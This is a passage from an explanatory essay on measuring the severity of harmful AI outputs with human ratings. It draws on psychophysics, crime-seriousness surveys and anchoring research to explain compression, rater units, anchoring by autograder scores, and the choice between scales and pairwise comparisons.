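Stevens's exponents depend partly on how wide a range of stimuli he used. In *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*, Poulton compared 21 of the exponents with the stimulus ranges used to measure them. Wider ranges went with lower exponents, and range accounted for 36 percent of the variance. In the experiment that gave brightness an exponent of 0.33, the brightest light was a million times as intense as the dimmest, while the strongest electric shock was only three times the weakest.

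We would expect this if people used a similar spread of numbers for everything. Someone whose highest number is always 100 times their lowest will have an exponent of 2 for a tenfold range of stimuli and one third for a millionfold range. Poulton's comparison involves sensations that differ in other ways too, but Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*, cite several experiments that found the same effect within a single sensation. They add that there is little evidence for individuals, as opposed to group averages. If the effect carries over to harm, ratings from the same people will rise less steeply with severity in a batch of outputs that runs from insults to nerve agents than in a batch of insults.

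People also narrow the range of whatever they control. Stevens and Greenbaum call this the regression effect in their paper *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment*. In one experiment, ten people heard a noise or saw a light for between 0.3 and 7 seconds and gave numbers proportional to how long it seemed to last. The exponents relating these numbers to real duration were 0.87 for noise and 0.93 for light. The experimenters then reversed the task, reading out numbers and asking people to produce a noise or light of matching length. People now narrowed the range of durations instead of the range of numbers, and the exponents rose to 1.20 and 1.16. The geometric mean of all four exponents is 1.03, so apparent duration probably grows almost in proportion to real duration, although neither task shows this by itself.

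Stevens and Greenbaum expect a regression effect whenever the match between two quantities is imperfect, meaning that people narrow the range of the quantity they control. They also report that harder judgments usually lower the exponent. Harm raters control only the numbers, so the effect should lower their exponents, especially when they are rushed or unsure. A developer could check for it by reversing the task, as Stevens and Greenbaum did, and asking raters to pick the output that matches a given number.

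Another difficulty is that magnitude estimation requires people to think in ratios. Psychologists in Germany tested this with 20 people who compared grey rectangles with a reference rectangle that had an assigned brightness of 10. Brighter rectangles got higher numbers in the first task, and darker rectangles did in the second. Someone thinking in ratios would give a rectangle twice as bright as the reference a 20 in the first task and a 5 in the second. Instead, participants' ratings of the brightest rectangles were more extreme, as ratios to 10, in the second task. They seem to have judged by the number of points between a rating and 10. Ratings of 1 and 100 both differ from 10 by a factor of ten, but 1 is only 9 points away and 100 is 90 points away.

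In a second experiment, with 34 people, one group first said whether each rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference and then used only numbers above 10 to say how many times brighter or darker. Their exponent was 0.55, against 0.44 for people using the ordinary scale. Another 19 people answered the brighter-or-darker question and then used the ordinary scale, and their exponent was 0.42, so the extra question did not cause the increase. In a third experiment, on the redness of coloured rectangles, the exponent was already above 1, and the new scale lowered it from 1.99 to 1.73.

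These were small groups, mostly of students, and the differences in exponents are modest. The ratings of weak stimuli changed far more. The palest red averaged about 0.14 on the ordinary scale and 3.8 on the revised one, nearly thirty times as high. If a project gives harm raters a reference item from the middle of the range, the largest errors of this kind will probably be in the ratings of harms milder than that item.

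### How people use large numbers

Poulton also asked 305 people to write down a number for the most intense sensation they could experience. The median was about 40 for the smell of coffee and about 1,000 for electric shock. One person gave the brightest light a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, and another answered "infinity" for cold. The answers were much less lopsided on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one, which led Poulton to suggest that people may use numbers logarithmically. Someone who does this treats the step from 100 to 1,000 as equal to the step from 10 to 100.

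The habit of treating a tenfold increase as a small step can distort ratings in either direction. A rater who reads that an attack would kill 1,000 people instead of 100 may feel that it is only slightly worse, and so understate the difference. A rater who wants to express a small difference may multiply their rating by ten, and so overstate it. Bernasconi and Seri use a model that separates these distortions, with one function for how strong people perceive a stimulus to be and another for how they use numbers. If both are power functions, with exponents b for perception and w for numbers, the observed exponent is b/w. If a rater's exponents were both 0.5, the observed exponent would be 1, and their ratings would look proportional to the harm despite both distortions.

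### Differences between people

Because so many things influence the exponent, published figures for loudness alone range from 0.24 to 0.85. Some of this variation comes from differences between laboratories, but people in the same laboratory also differ. In *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*, Fagot and Pokorny (1989) had 12 people judge the same tones and weights. Individual exponents ranged from 0.26 to 0.54 for loudness and from 0.55 to 1.75 for heaviness. If harm raters differed as much as these listeners did, one would report a thousandfold difference in severity as a factor of 6 and another as a factor of 42.

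The exponent also depends on how people are asked to judge. The average exponent for heaviness was 1.02 when Fagot and Pokorny's participants judged weights one at a time and 1.35 when they compared each weight with a standard. Bernasconi and Seri show that a power function tends to fit pooled data better than it fits individuals, so a developer who fits one exponent to everyone's harm ratings may get a smooth curve that describes few of the raters.

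### Why category ratings are curved

When people judge the same items on a category scale and by magnitude estimation, the category ratings usually rise more and more slowly as the magnitude estimates increase. The curve is often close to a logarithm.

The likely reason is that people try to make each step on a category scale feel equally large, and a given difference in severity feels smaller between severe harms than between mild ones. A harm of severity 20 is plainly worse than one of severity 10, but a harm of severity 1,010 is hard to tell from one of severity 1,000. For a step at the top of the scale to feel as large as the step from 10 to 20, severity might have to rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Equal steps on the scale would then stand for equal ratios of severity, so ratings would rise with the logarithm of severity.

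Stevens found a related pattern, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics describes in its report on crime severity. When researchers build a scale from how often people confuse items or how much their judgments vary, the scale is roughly proportional to the logarithm of magnitude estimates. This holds for things like crimes as well as for lights and sounds. The pattern supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because category ratings are not a count of confusions.

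Rater D, who gave W, X, Y and Z the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, used an exactly logarithmic scale, in which each level stands for ten times the severity of the one below. Anyone who knew this could recover the severities by subtracting one from each level and raising 10 to that power. But the factor of ten can't be worked out from the levels alone. If each step stood for a tripling, Z would be 27 times as bad as W instead of 1,000 times. A developer who treats the levels as amounts would conclude that Z is only four times as bad as W.

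A bounded scale does not always flatten judgments. In *Consistency of perceptual response variability in size estimation and reproduction tasks*, Yu, Lin and colleagues asked 180 people to estimate the diameters of circles on a slider from 0 to 200 millimetres and to adjust circles to stated diameters. Responses rose more steeply with size on the slider than in the adjustment task, and they also varied more from person to person. But the largest circle was only 1.6 times as wide as the smallest, so people did not have to fit a wide range onto the scale.

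### How serious is a crime?

Crimes resemble AI harms more than lights and weights do. In the 1960s, the FBI's crime index added up offences, so a robbery that put the victim in hospital counted the same as one that injured nobody. Counting unsafe outputs raises the same problem. In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang proposed weighting offences by how serious people thought they were. They collected ratings from police officers, juvenile court judges and university students, and had students rate a set of 21 offences on both an 11-level category scale and an open-ended magnitude scale.

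Other researchers repeated the exercise in Canada, Puerto Rico, Taiwan and Norway and found strong correlations with the earlier results. But a strong correlation is little evidence against compression. Rater A's and rater C's numbers for W, X, Y and Z correlate at 0.98, although the two raters disagree about the ratio between Z and W by a factor of more than 30. The Norwegian replication is a real example. The ratings of 25 Norwegian students correlated at 0.90 with Canadian ratings and 0.96 with those of Harvard students, but a tenfold increase in the Norwegian ratings corresponded to only about a fourfold increase in the others.

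The largest study followed in 1977, when 60,000 American adults took part in the *National Survey of Crime Severity* (Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues, 1985). The survey covered 204 brief descriptions of crimes. Each person rated 25 of them and could answer with any number, however large. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime*, the modulus was the theft of a bicycle parked on the street, with a seriousness of 10. The final scores ranged from 0.2 for a child playing truant to 72.1 for a bomb that kills 20 people.

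Some of the descriptions differ only in the number of deaths or the amount of money, so we can calculate the exponents that the scores imply.

| Crime | Smaller amount (score) | Larger amount (score) | Ratio of amounts | Ratio of scores | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building | 1 death (43.9) | 20 deaths (72.1) | 20 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| Factory polluting a city's water | 1 death (19.9) | 20 deaths (39.1) | 20 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
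| Theft from outside a building | $10 (1.7) | $10,000 (10.9) | 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.27 |
| Robbery at gunpoint, nobody hurt | $10 (9.4) | $1,000 (9.7) | 100 | 1.03 | 0.01 |

All four exponents are far below 1. The robbery exponent makes sense because being threatened with a gun is serious whatever the robber takes. The same reasoning partly explains the bombing and pollution exponents, because people were also rating the act. A bomb that injures nobody scores 24.5, and pollution with no stated victims scores 13.0. If we subtract these scores, 20 deaths add about 2.5 times as much as one death to the bombing score and 3.8 times as much to the pollution score. Both ratios are still far below 20, and they are only rough because critics of the method dispute whether seriousness scores can be added and subtracted.

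"Seriousness" also includes blame. A factory that knowingly pollutes the water and kills 20 people scores 39.1, almost the same as a man who stabs his wife to death (39.2). Few people would say these crimes do equal harm. The exponents may be low partly because the bomber's intentions are much the same however many people die.

A few scores are even in the wrong order. A bomb that injures 20 people scores 30.5, but one that injures a single person scores 33.0. Arson that causes $500,000 of damage scores 22.3, and arson that causes $100,000 scores 24.9. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests this may be because no rater saw all 204 crimes, so the people rating one version may never have seen the other. If so, having everyone use the same bicycle theft for comparison was not enough to prevent reversals.

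The most thorough early critic, G. N. G. Rose, objected in 1966 that Sellin and Wolfgang's raters did not represent the public, and that people cannot really judge an event apart from who did it and to whom. The national survey resolved the first objection. The second is harder to dismiss because, although a later study concluded that the offender's intent mattered little to such ratings, the gap between the ratings for the factory and the bomb suggests that it matters a good deal. Stanley Turner, who reviewed the research in 1978, accepted that the original weights were not the best representation of the data but thought the scale had survived repeated testing.

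### Compression built into the scale

Even rater A could not fit large ratios onto a bounded scale. The scale in *MME-Safety* has the same limit, and it puts everything from a single death to a catastrophe between 7 and 10. The paper's autograder, GPT-4o, gave a 10 to a request for help developing a nuclear weapon and a 3 to a question about improper ways to make easy money in a bar. If these scores are read as amounts of harm, the weapon request is about three times as bad as the bar question.

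The benchmark treats scores as amounts. Part of a model's overall score comes from multiplying the share of its answers that are harmful by the average severity of those answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 1 percent of one model's answers are harmful and all of those score 10, the product is 0.01 × 1 = 0.010. If 4 percent of another model's answers are harmful and all of those score 3, the product is 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012, so the second model looks more dangerous.

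In *MME-Safety*, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about the severity of harmful answers 92 percent of the time. But this check converts the scores into pairwise comparisons, so it tests whether GPT-4o puts answers in the right order, not whether the gaps between its scores are the right size.

### Rare disasters and common minor harms

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a model. Version P produces output Z (severity 1,000) in 0.1 percent of its answers, and version Q produces output X (severity 10) in 5 percent. All their other answers are harmless. Multiplying frequency by severity gives an expected harm per answer of 1.0 for P and 0.5 for Q, so the developer should choose Q.

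Rater C's ratings would lead the developer to choose P. C rates Z at 31.6 and X at 3.2, which gives an expected harm of about 0.03 for P and 0.16 for Q. The table shows the same calculation for other exponents.

| Exponent | Expected harm, version P | Expected harm, version Q | Version that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Q |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 | about equal |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.16 | P |
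| 0.27 (as for thefts) | 0.006 | 0.09 | P |

Even mild compression of the ratings is enough to reverse the choice, which happens once the exponent falls below about 0.85. Compression always favours the version with the rarer and more severe failures, and collecting more ratings won't help if most raters compress.

Compression doesn't change how one rater ranks items, and a threshold still works if it is set for that rater's numbers. But when raters with different exponents rate different items, the combined ranking becomes unreliable, as it does when raters use private units. For example, if only A rates Y and only C rates Z, Y scores 100 and Z scores 31.6, so Y appears worse than Z even though both raters use the same unit.

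### Is there a true ratio?

The example assumes that Z is 100 times as bad as X. C's ratings can be called compressed only if there is a correct ratio that they fall short of. In Stevens's experiments, S was the physical intensity of a light or sound. An exponent of 0.33 for brightness did not mean people were making a mistake, since a light with eight times the intensity may really look only twice as bright. Harm has no physical intensity to compare the ratings with.

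People may not have ratios of severity in mind. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued in the 1970s that people asked for ratios can't make sense of the task and judge differences instead. If he was right, a rater who calls one harm "ten times as bad" as another is reporting a large difference, and a statistician has no underlying ratio to recover.

Counting deaths or dollars provides a partial check on severity ratings. If a developer decides that every death counts equally, then 20 deaths are 20 times as bad as one, and scores of 72.1 and 43.9 understate the difference. Someone who cares mainly about the bomber's guilt could accept the same two scores as accurate. Ratings cannot settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what severity should measure. The correct ratio is even less clear for harms with nothing to count, such as humiliation or a loss of privacy. But a developer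 who averages severity ratings is already assuming that their ratios are correct, because the average treats one output rated 10 as exactly as bad as ten outputs rated 1.

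## When numbers seen earlier pull the rating

Anchoring comes from the task itself, unlike private units and compression, which raters bring to it. An anchor is a number that people see before making a judgment and that pulls their answer towards it. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) describes the best-known demonstration, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. Groups that saw higher numbers gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

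### Which numbers become anchors

People have to pay attention to a number before it affects them. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson review, people did calculations with large numbers before estimating how common cancer is. Five pages of calculations raised their estimates, but one page did not. An earlier number also has the most effect when it measures the same thing as the answer. When people estimated the height of the Brandenburg Gate, a suggested height pulled their answers more strongly than a suggested width, though both were in metres.

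By these standards, a progress counter in the corner of a labelling screen or the quantity of a chemical in a user's prompt probably has little effect on harm ratings. A severity score suggested by a model is much more likely to anchor the rating, because it is a possible answer to the question the rater is considering.

Absurd numbers can also anchor estimates. People who had considered the year 1215 or 1992 as the date of Einstein's first visit to the United States shifted their estimates as much as people who had considered 1905 or 1939. In another study, most participants said the anchor had not influenced them, although it had. A developer therefore can't rely on asking raters whether an earlier number influenced them.

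Psychologists have several explanations for the effect. According to the oldest, people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop at the first value that seems plausible, so their answer stays too close to the anchor. Another is that the anchor is fresh in people's minds when they look for a number. The selective accessibility model emphasizes how people compare the item with the anchor. Someone who considers whether an output deserves a 90 looks for reasons why it might, and still has those reasons in mind when choosing a rating. Scale distortion theory holds that the anchor changes only the number people attach to the item, not their impression of it.

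If selective accessibility is right, a high anchor makes the output itself seem more harmful, and the rater might also pick it as the more harmful of two outputs. If scale distortion is right, the anchor changes only the number the rater gives, and comparisons between outputs remain sound. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the evidence favours neither theory and that each may explain some aspects of anchoring.

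### How large the pull is

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one. On average, the two groups' answers differ by 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If harm ratings from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20 points and the effect carried over in full, ratings would be about 16.5 points higher after a high anchor than after a low one.

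The effect varies widely around this average, and about 94 percent of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies instead of chance. The effect is smaller, and may disappear, when people see the number only incidentally, when it comes from a random source or when it measures something else. The result for random numbers is a little surprising given the wheel of fortune experiment. People may often treat an anchor as a hint, which they have less reason to do when the number is random. Raters could easily take a model's suggested score as a hint.

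Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants who set damages or prison terms. The decisions of people who saw an anchor differed by 0.58 standard deviations from those of people who saw none, and the decisions of people who saw high and low anchors differed by 0.91. After a correction for publication bias, these figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62.

They also found that anchors swayed lawyers, judges and law students slightly less than laypeople, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Irrelevant anchors had almost as much effect as relevant ones. Asking participants first whether the right answer was above or below the anchor made no clear difference.

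The results for bounded scales are the most useful for harm ratings, because most AI projects use such scales. Bystranowski and colleagues expected an upper limit to weaken anchoring. In studies that compared high and low anchors, the effect was smaller on bounded scales (0.75) than on open ones (1.07). In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, it was larger on bounded scales (0.79 against 0.54). Neither difference was statistically significant, so an upper limit does not seem to protect reliably against anchoring. But the bounded scales in these studies were mostly ranges of prison terms or capped sums of money. A scale of five levels, each with a written definition, may be less prone to anchoring, since a rater who moves up a level has to accept a different description of the harm.

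### Demands from $100 to $1 billion

In a 1996 jury experiment with undergraduates, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein tested the effect of extreme anchors. They used a real case in which a woman sought compensation for an injury, and varied only the amount she asked for. *What determines how juries decide?* gives the four demands as $100, $20,000, $5 million and $1 billion. The researchers chose $1 billion because it seemed outlandish enough to turn people against her.

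The plaintiff's award rose with each larger demand, including the largest, $1 billion. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated that the three higher demands raised awards by 1.23, 1.94 and 2.47 standard deviations compared with the $100 demand. These are very large effects, but each comparison involves only 11 to 14 people, and the first could be due to chance. The billion-dollar result also calls for some caution because, in the pooled legal studies, moderate anchors tended to have more effect than very high ones.

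Participants awarded more to a woman who asked for more, even though they thought she was more selfish and less generous, and did not think she had suffered more or had higher expenses. Because the award changed while their view of the harm did not, this result fits scale distortion theory well. It also rules out one innocent explanation, that jurors took a high demand as evidence of a serious injury.

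### Meaningful and arbitrary numbers

Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna have a more favourable view of anchors. In their model, jurors first form a rough sense of whether an award should be low, medium or high, and then look for a number that fits. They can use a number with a familiar meaning, such as a year's income, to work out what "low" or "high" amounts to in dollars.

Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, tested whether numbers seen earlier pull damage awards. They had 154 undergraduates read about a negligence case and award damages for pain and suffering. Before choosing an amount, most of the students said whether the award should be above or below a given number, either $50,000 or $1.5 million. Some read that this number was the median income (yearly for $50,000, lifetime for $1.5 million), and others that it was the cost of renovating the courtroom. A control group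 saw no number.

| What the number stood for | Average award after $50,000 | Average award after $1.5 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $78,483 | $552,433 | 7.0 |
| Courtroom renovations | $80,117 | $350,567 | 4.4 |

The $1.5 million anchor produced higher awards when it was presented as income than when it was presented as a renovation cost, but awards varied so much that the difference was not significant. After the researchers adjusted for participants' opinions of the two parties and for personal differences such as skill with numbers, the income figures affected awards significantly more than the renovation costs did. In that analysis, awards did not differ significantly between the two renovation costs.

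Hans and colleagues see this as support for giving jurors meaningful numbers, but the case for treating arbitrary numbers as harmless is weaker. In a simpler analysis that averaged each person's award with the lowest and highest amounts they would accept, the higher renovation cost led to significantly higher figures than the lower one. Renovation costs should not affect compensation for pain, but they apparently did. Participants also rated the income figures as only moderately meaningful, at about 4 to 4.5 out of 7, so the experiment compared arbitrary numbers with fairly weak guidance.

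An earlier experiment by the same group found that awards varied less after a meaningful anchor than after an arbitrary one or none. This agreement is valuable if the anchor is a good guide to the right answer, but a poor anchor makes people agree on a worse answer. Although a developer collecting harm ratings can choose reference values to give raters a common unit, numbers that nobody chose for that purpose cause problems.

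In the 2018 experiment, awards also varied most among people who described their own award as "medium". If harm raters behave the same way, they will disagree most in the middle of the scale, where many projects put their thresholds.

### The item before

Raters have an anchor even when the screen shows no numbers, because they remember the output they just judged and the rating they gave it. Psychologists have observed such sequential effects in magnitude estimation and in tasks where people sort sounds into categories. *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling* (DeCarlo and Cross, 1990) reviews this research. On average, people give a sound a higher number after a louder sound than after a quieter one.

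A small addition to the power function can describe this pull. In logarithms,

log R = log k + (a − c) log S + c log S′,

where S′ is the severity of the previous item and c is the strength of its pull. The other symbols keep their earlier meanings. If c is zero, the equation reduces to the ordinary power function.

Fits to three sets of magnitude estimates gave values for c of 0.055, 0.100 and 0.177. Even values this small can have a large effect on ratings, because harms cover a wide range. Output Z is 1,000 times as severe as W, so an output would get a rating 1,000ᶜ times as high after Z as after W. That is about 1.5, 2.0 and 3.4 times as high for the three values of c. These figures assume that harm raters respond to the previous item as strongly as people judging sounds and similar stimuli do.

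The previous item's influence also adds to compression. A developer who ignores it and fits an ordinary power function will get an exponent of a − c instead of the rater's true exponent, a. If a is 1 and c is 0.1, the fitted exponent will be 0.9. David Cross suggested that this might explain the regression effect, the narrowing of responses that Stevens and Greenbaum described.

It is harder to say whether people respond to the previous item or to the number they gave it, since the two usually rise and fall together. When researchers put both into one equation, ratings moved towards the previous answer and away from the previous item. DeCarlo and Cross show that this odd pattern can arise without any direct influence from either. Suppose a rater's errors drift, so that each error e is partly left over from the last one:

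e = ρe′ + u,

where e′ is the previous error, ρ is the share that carries over and u is new random error. The previous error is whatever part of the previous rating the power function failed to predict, so e′ = log R′ − log k − a log S′. Substituting this into the power function gives

log R = (1 − ρ) log k + a log S + ρ log R′ − ρa log S′ + u.

The previous rating R′ now has a positive coefficient and the previous item S′ a negative one, even though only the error carries over from one rating to the next. Drifting attention, motivation or strategy could have this effect. DeCarlo and Cross propose a model that combines such drift with a real influence from the previous item.

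In the studies reviewed, the coefficient for the previous answer was 0.5 or less. With a coefficient of 0.5, a rater who gives one output twice their usual number will give the next about 1.4 times their usual number, and the one after that about 1.2 times. Two consecutive ratings by the same person therefore provide less independent information than two from different sessions.

The usual remedy is to show each rater the items in a different random order. If a project sorts outputs by topic instead, a mild chemistry question might always appear among requests for nerve agents, and raters would consistently overrate it. In random order, the same question follows a grave output for some raters and a trivial one for others, so the errors tend to cancel in the average. The errors remain in each individual rating, so they can't cancel when an item has only one rater. A developer should also store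 the order each rater saw, because nobody can estimate c or ρ without it.

### Anchors on the rating screen

A score suggested by a model meets nearly every condition for a strong anchor. It uses the same scale as the answer, refers to the same harm, and appears just before the rater decides. To accept or correct it, the rater also has to consider whether the right answer is higher or lower, as participants in the courtroom experiment did. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators, for example, saw GPT-4's critiques and suggested labels while they worked.

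Every rater of an output sees the same suggested number, so any error in it pulls all their ratings in the same direction, and adding more raters won't remove that error. The suggestion may still be right, and moving towards a well-informed one is a sensible use of evidence. A tired rater may also do better with it.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Three raters would give an output 40, 50 and 60 on their own. After seeing a model score of 90, each moves 40 percent of the way towards it, to 60, 66 and 72. The range of their ratings shrinks from 20 points to 12, so the raters appear more reliable. If their original average of 50 was right, the new average is 16 points too high. The raters also appear to confirm the model's score, because the gap between it and their average has fallen from 40 points to 24.

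Developers who use human ratings to check an autograder should therefore hide its score until the rater has answered. If they want raters to benefit from the score, they can show it afterwards, allow a revision and store both ratings. The first rating is then a fair check on the autograder, and the difference between the two ratings shows how far the score moved the rater. Showing only the autograder's written critique would remove the number, but a persuasive critique could still change the rating.

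The starting position of a slider is another possible anchor. If the handle starts at 50, raters see that number before every answer and have to move away from it. A handle left at 50 is also ambiguous, since the rater may have chosen the midpoint or skipped the question. The simplest solution is to show no handle until the rater clicks on the scale. This takes almost no work and makes skipped questions visible, so it is worth doing even if the anchoring effect is small.

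The maximum of a scale can distort answers when the numbers have a meaning of their own. In the legal studies, caps on damages pulled awards by about one standard deviation compared with no cap, although this estimate comes from only five effect sizes. This is a distortion because a dollar is worth the same with or without a cap. A form that asks how many people an output could harm and accepts answers up to 1,000 has the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, raters need the maximum to know what a 60 means, and somebody who would give 6 out of 10 should give 60 out of 100.

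Instructions can also contain anchors. If a guide explains the scale with "for example, 70", every rater sees a number on the same scale they will use for their ratings. This may influence ratings less than a number shown beside every item, because raters usually read instructions once, at the start. Developers can avoid this influence by explaining how to enter a rating without using a specific number, or by giving several numbers from across the scale.

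A developer can measure any of these effects by randomly assigning raters to two versions of the screen and comparing each group's average ratings of the same outputs. One group might see a slider that starts at 20 and the other one that starts at 80. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) planned for at least 50 people in each group, which they calculated would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Many labelling projects have fewer raters than that and would need many ratings from each person to detect an effect that size.

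### Balancing high and low anchors

A developer who can't remove an anchor might try varying it, starting half the raters from a low number and half from a high one in the hope that the two pulls cancel out. Showing each rater both a low and a high number is based on the same idea.

Imhoff and Nickolaus studied the second arrangement. They gave 475 German law students the file of a manslaughter case and the sentences demanded by the prosecution and the defence. The prosecution asked for 105 or 153 months in prison, and the defence for 75 or 27. Both demands influenced the sentences the students chose, and the order of the demands made no difference. The data best fit the idea that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. A pair of balanced anchors can therefore produce a reasonable average while pushing individual answers further apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge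 that following a demand may be a rational use of information, since the lawyers know the case.

The average may not be right either, because high and low anchors don't necessarily shift ratings by the same amount. In the courtroom experiment, people's figures, averaged over their award and the lowest and highest amounts they would accept, came to about $167,000 with no anchor, $106,000 after the lower renovation cost and $405,000 after the higher one. The midpoint of the two anchored figures is about $255,000, roughly 50% above the unanchored one. These averages are imprecise, with about 30 people in each group, but dollar amounts can rise much further than they can fall. On a bounded scale, the imbalance would depend on where the item belongs. For example, the rating of an output that deserves a 5 out of 100 can move up much further than down.

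Varying the starting number is more useful for measuring anchoring than for removing it, because a developer can then see how much ratings depend on that number. A single fixed starting number would hide this dependence.

### Warnings, payment and screening

Chapman and Johnson report that warning participants about the anchor's influence failed in two studies. Paying people for accuracy made no difference in three experiments and may have helped slightly in a fourth, which also posted participants' scores publicly. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers far more studies, is somewhat more encouraging, since effects tended to be smaller where researchers used incentives or tried to correct the bias. Warnings and payment are probably worth trying where an anchor has to stay on the screen, but hiding the number is more dependable.

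Developers have good reason to doubt that testing raters for anchoring and dismissing those most prone to it would work. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) combined data from more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that most tests of individual susceptibility have very low reliability. In the few cases where reliability was acceptable, it was questionable whether the scores measured susceptibility to anchoring at all.

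Anchoring has a large effect, but it is hard to measure in individuals. An experimenter can compare the average answers of a group given a high anchor and a group given a low one, because ordinary differences between people largely cancel out. Measuring the effect on one person requires knowing what that person would have answered without the anchor, and people can't give a fresh answer to a question they have already considered. Someone who gives a high rating after a high anchor may be easily swayed, or may think the output is very harmful. Screening raters with a test this unreliable would remove people more or less at random, and many who failed once would pass if tested again. It could also remove raters who take severe harms more seriously than their colleagues do.

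## Choosing between rating scales, comparisons and open-ended numbers

Developers can ask raters for a level on a category scale, a position on a slider, a choice between two outputs, the most and least severe of a small set, or any positive number. These formats differ in cost and in how prone they are to raters' private units, compression and anchoring. Most experiments that compare them used words, paintings or chatbot replies. The few that dealt with harm used insults, hate speech and biased remarks, which are only a small part of the harms that raters for AI training see.

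### Levels and sliders

On a category scale, a rater reads one output and picks the level whose description fits best. This takes one reading and one click per output. The ratings put outputs in a rough order, with many ties. If the levels describe consequences, their meaning is fixed, so a 3 this month stands for the same kind of harm as a 3 last month. The upper limit restricts how much raters' private units can differ, but compression and anchoring still affect the ratings. A slider from 0 to 100 has finer steps but otherwise much the same strengths and weaknesses.

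*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs for rating one item at a time: a seven-level scale, a slider with a handle, and a blank line that raters click. Raters judged how positive 100 product reviews were, and each review received ten ratings under each design. The reliability of a single rating was .74 for both the seven-level scale and the slider, and .64 for the blank line. The slider was also the fastest.

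This result counts somewhat against hiding a slider's handle until the rater clicks, though raters can also agree more because they anchor on the handle's starting position. The averages from all three designs correlated about equally well with the reviewers' own star ratings, at .88. The blank line therefore made individual ratings noisier without making the averages noticeably less accurate.

The range of the scale seems to matter little. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, in sessions about a week apart. Twenty-five of the items were texts rated for toxicity. For these, the average of all 12 students' scores had a reliability of .95 on the 0–5 scale, .93 on 0–10 and .94 on 0–100. The standard formula gives an estimated reliability for a single student of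 about .63, .53 and .58. With only 25 texts, these differences are too small to rank the scales.

The students could use fractions on every scale, so they could answer 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore does not show whether whole numbers from 0 to 5 work as well as whole numbers from 0 to 100. The 0–5 scale had a small advantage for checking autograders. Over all 150 items, agreement between the students' average and the average of six language models was .85 on 0–5, .81 on 0–10 and .84 on 0–100.

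### Turning choices into distances

Private units and compression do not affect pairwise comparisons, which is why raters A, B and C agreed on every pair. Comparisons are also less prone to anchoring, although seeing a model's suggested scores beside the two outputs could still sway raters.

The amount of rating work depends on how many pairs a developer needs. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, as *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* reports, and 14,000 items form about 98 million. In practice nobody has raters judge them all. A developer can use a sample of pairs, or choose each new pair based on earlier answers, as a sorting program does. Reward models need even fewer, because they learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt.

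The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use to turn score gaps into probabilities, also works in reverse. If a share p of raters call the first output more severe, the distance between the scores is

R(first) − R(second) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and p / (1 − p) is the odds of that choice. If 75 percent of raters pick Y over X, the odds are 3 to 1 and the distance is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 99 percent do, the odds are 99 to 1 and the distance is about 4.6.

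Distances between scores add up across comparisons. Suppose 75 percent of raters pick Y over X and 75 percent pick Z over Y. Each distance is about 1.1, so Z is 2.2 above X. That corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that 90 percent of raters will pick Z over X. A developer can test this by asking raters to compare X and Z directly. If only 60 percent pick Z, no set of scores fits all three results, perhaps because raters judge different pairs by different criteria.

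Odds of 3 to 1 mean that raters picked one harm as more severe three times as often as the other, not that it is three times as severe. In the invented example, Y is ten times as severe as X, and the model gives no way to predict what share of raters would notice.

### Pairs that everyone orders the same way

If 20 raters compare W with Z and all of them call Z worse, p is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Any increase in the distance between the two scores makes the observed choices slightly more probable, so a program fitting the model keeps moving the scores apart until something stops it.

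One common fix is to add half a vote to each side. With 20 unanimous raters, the odds become 20.5 to 0.5, or 41 to 1, and the distance is 3.7. With 200 unanimous raters, the odds become 401 to 1 and the distance is 6.0, even though the harms are the same.

Unanimous choices set a lower limit on the true distance. If 86 percent of all possible raters would choose Z, a sample of 20 would be unanimous about one time in 20. The distance is therefore probably at least 1.8, but it could be any size above that.

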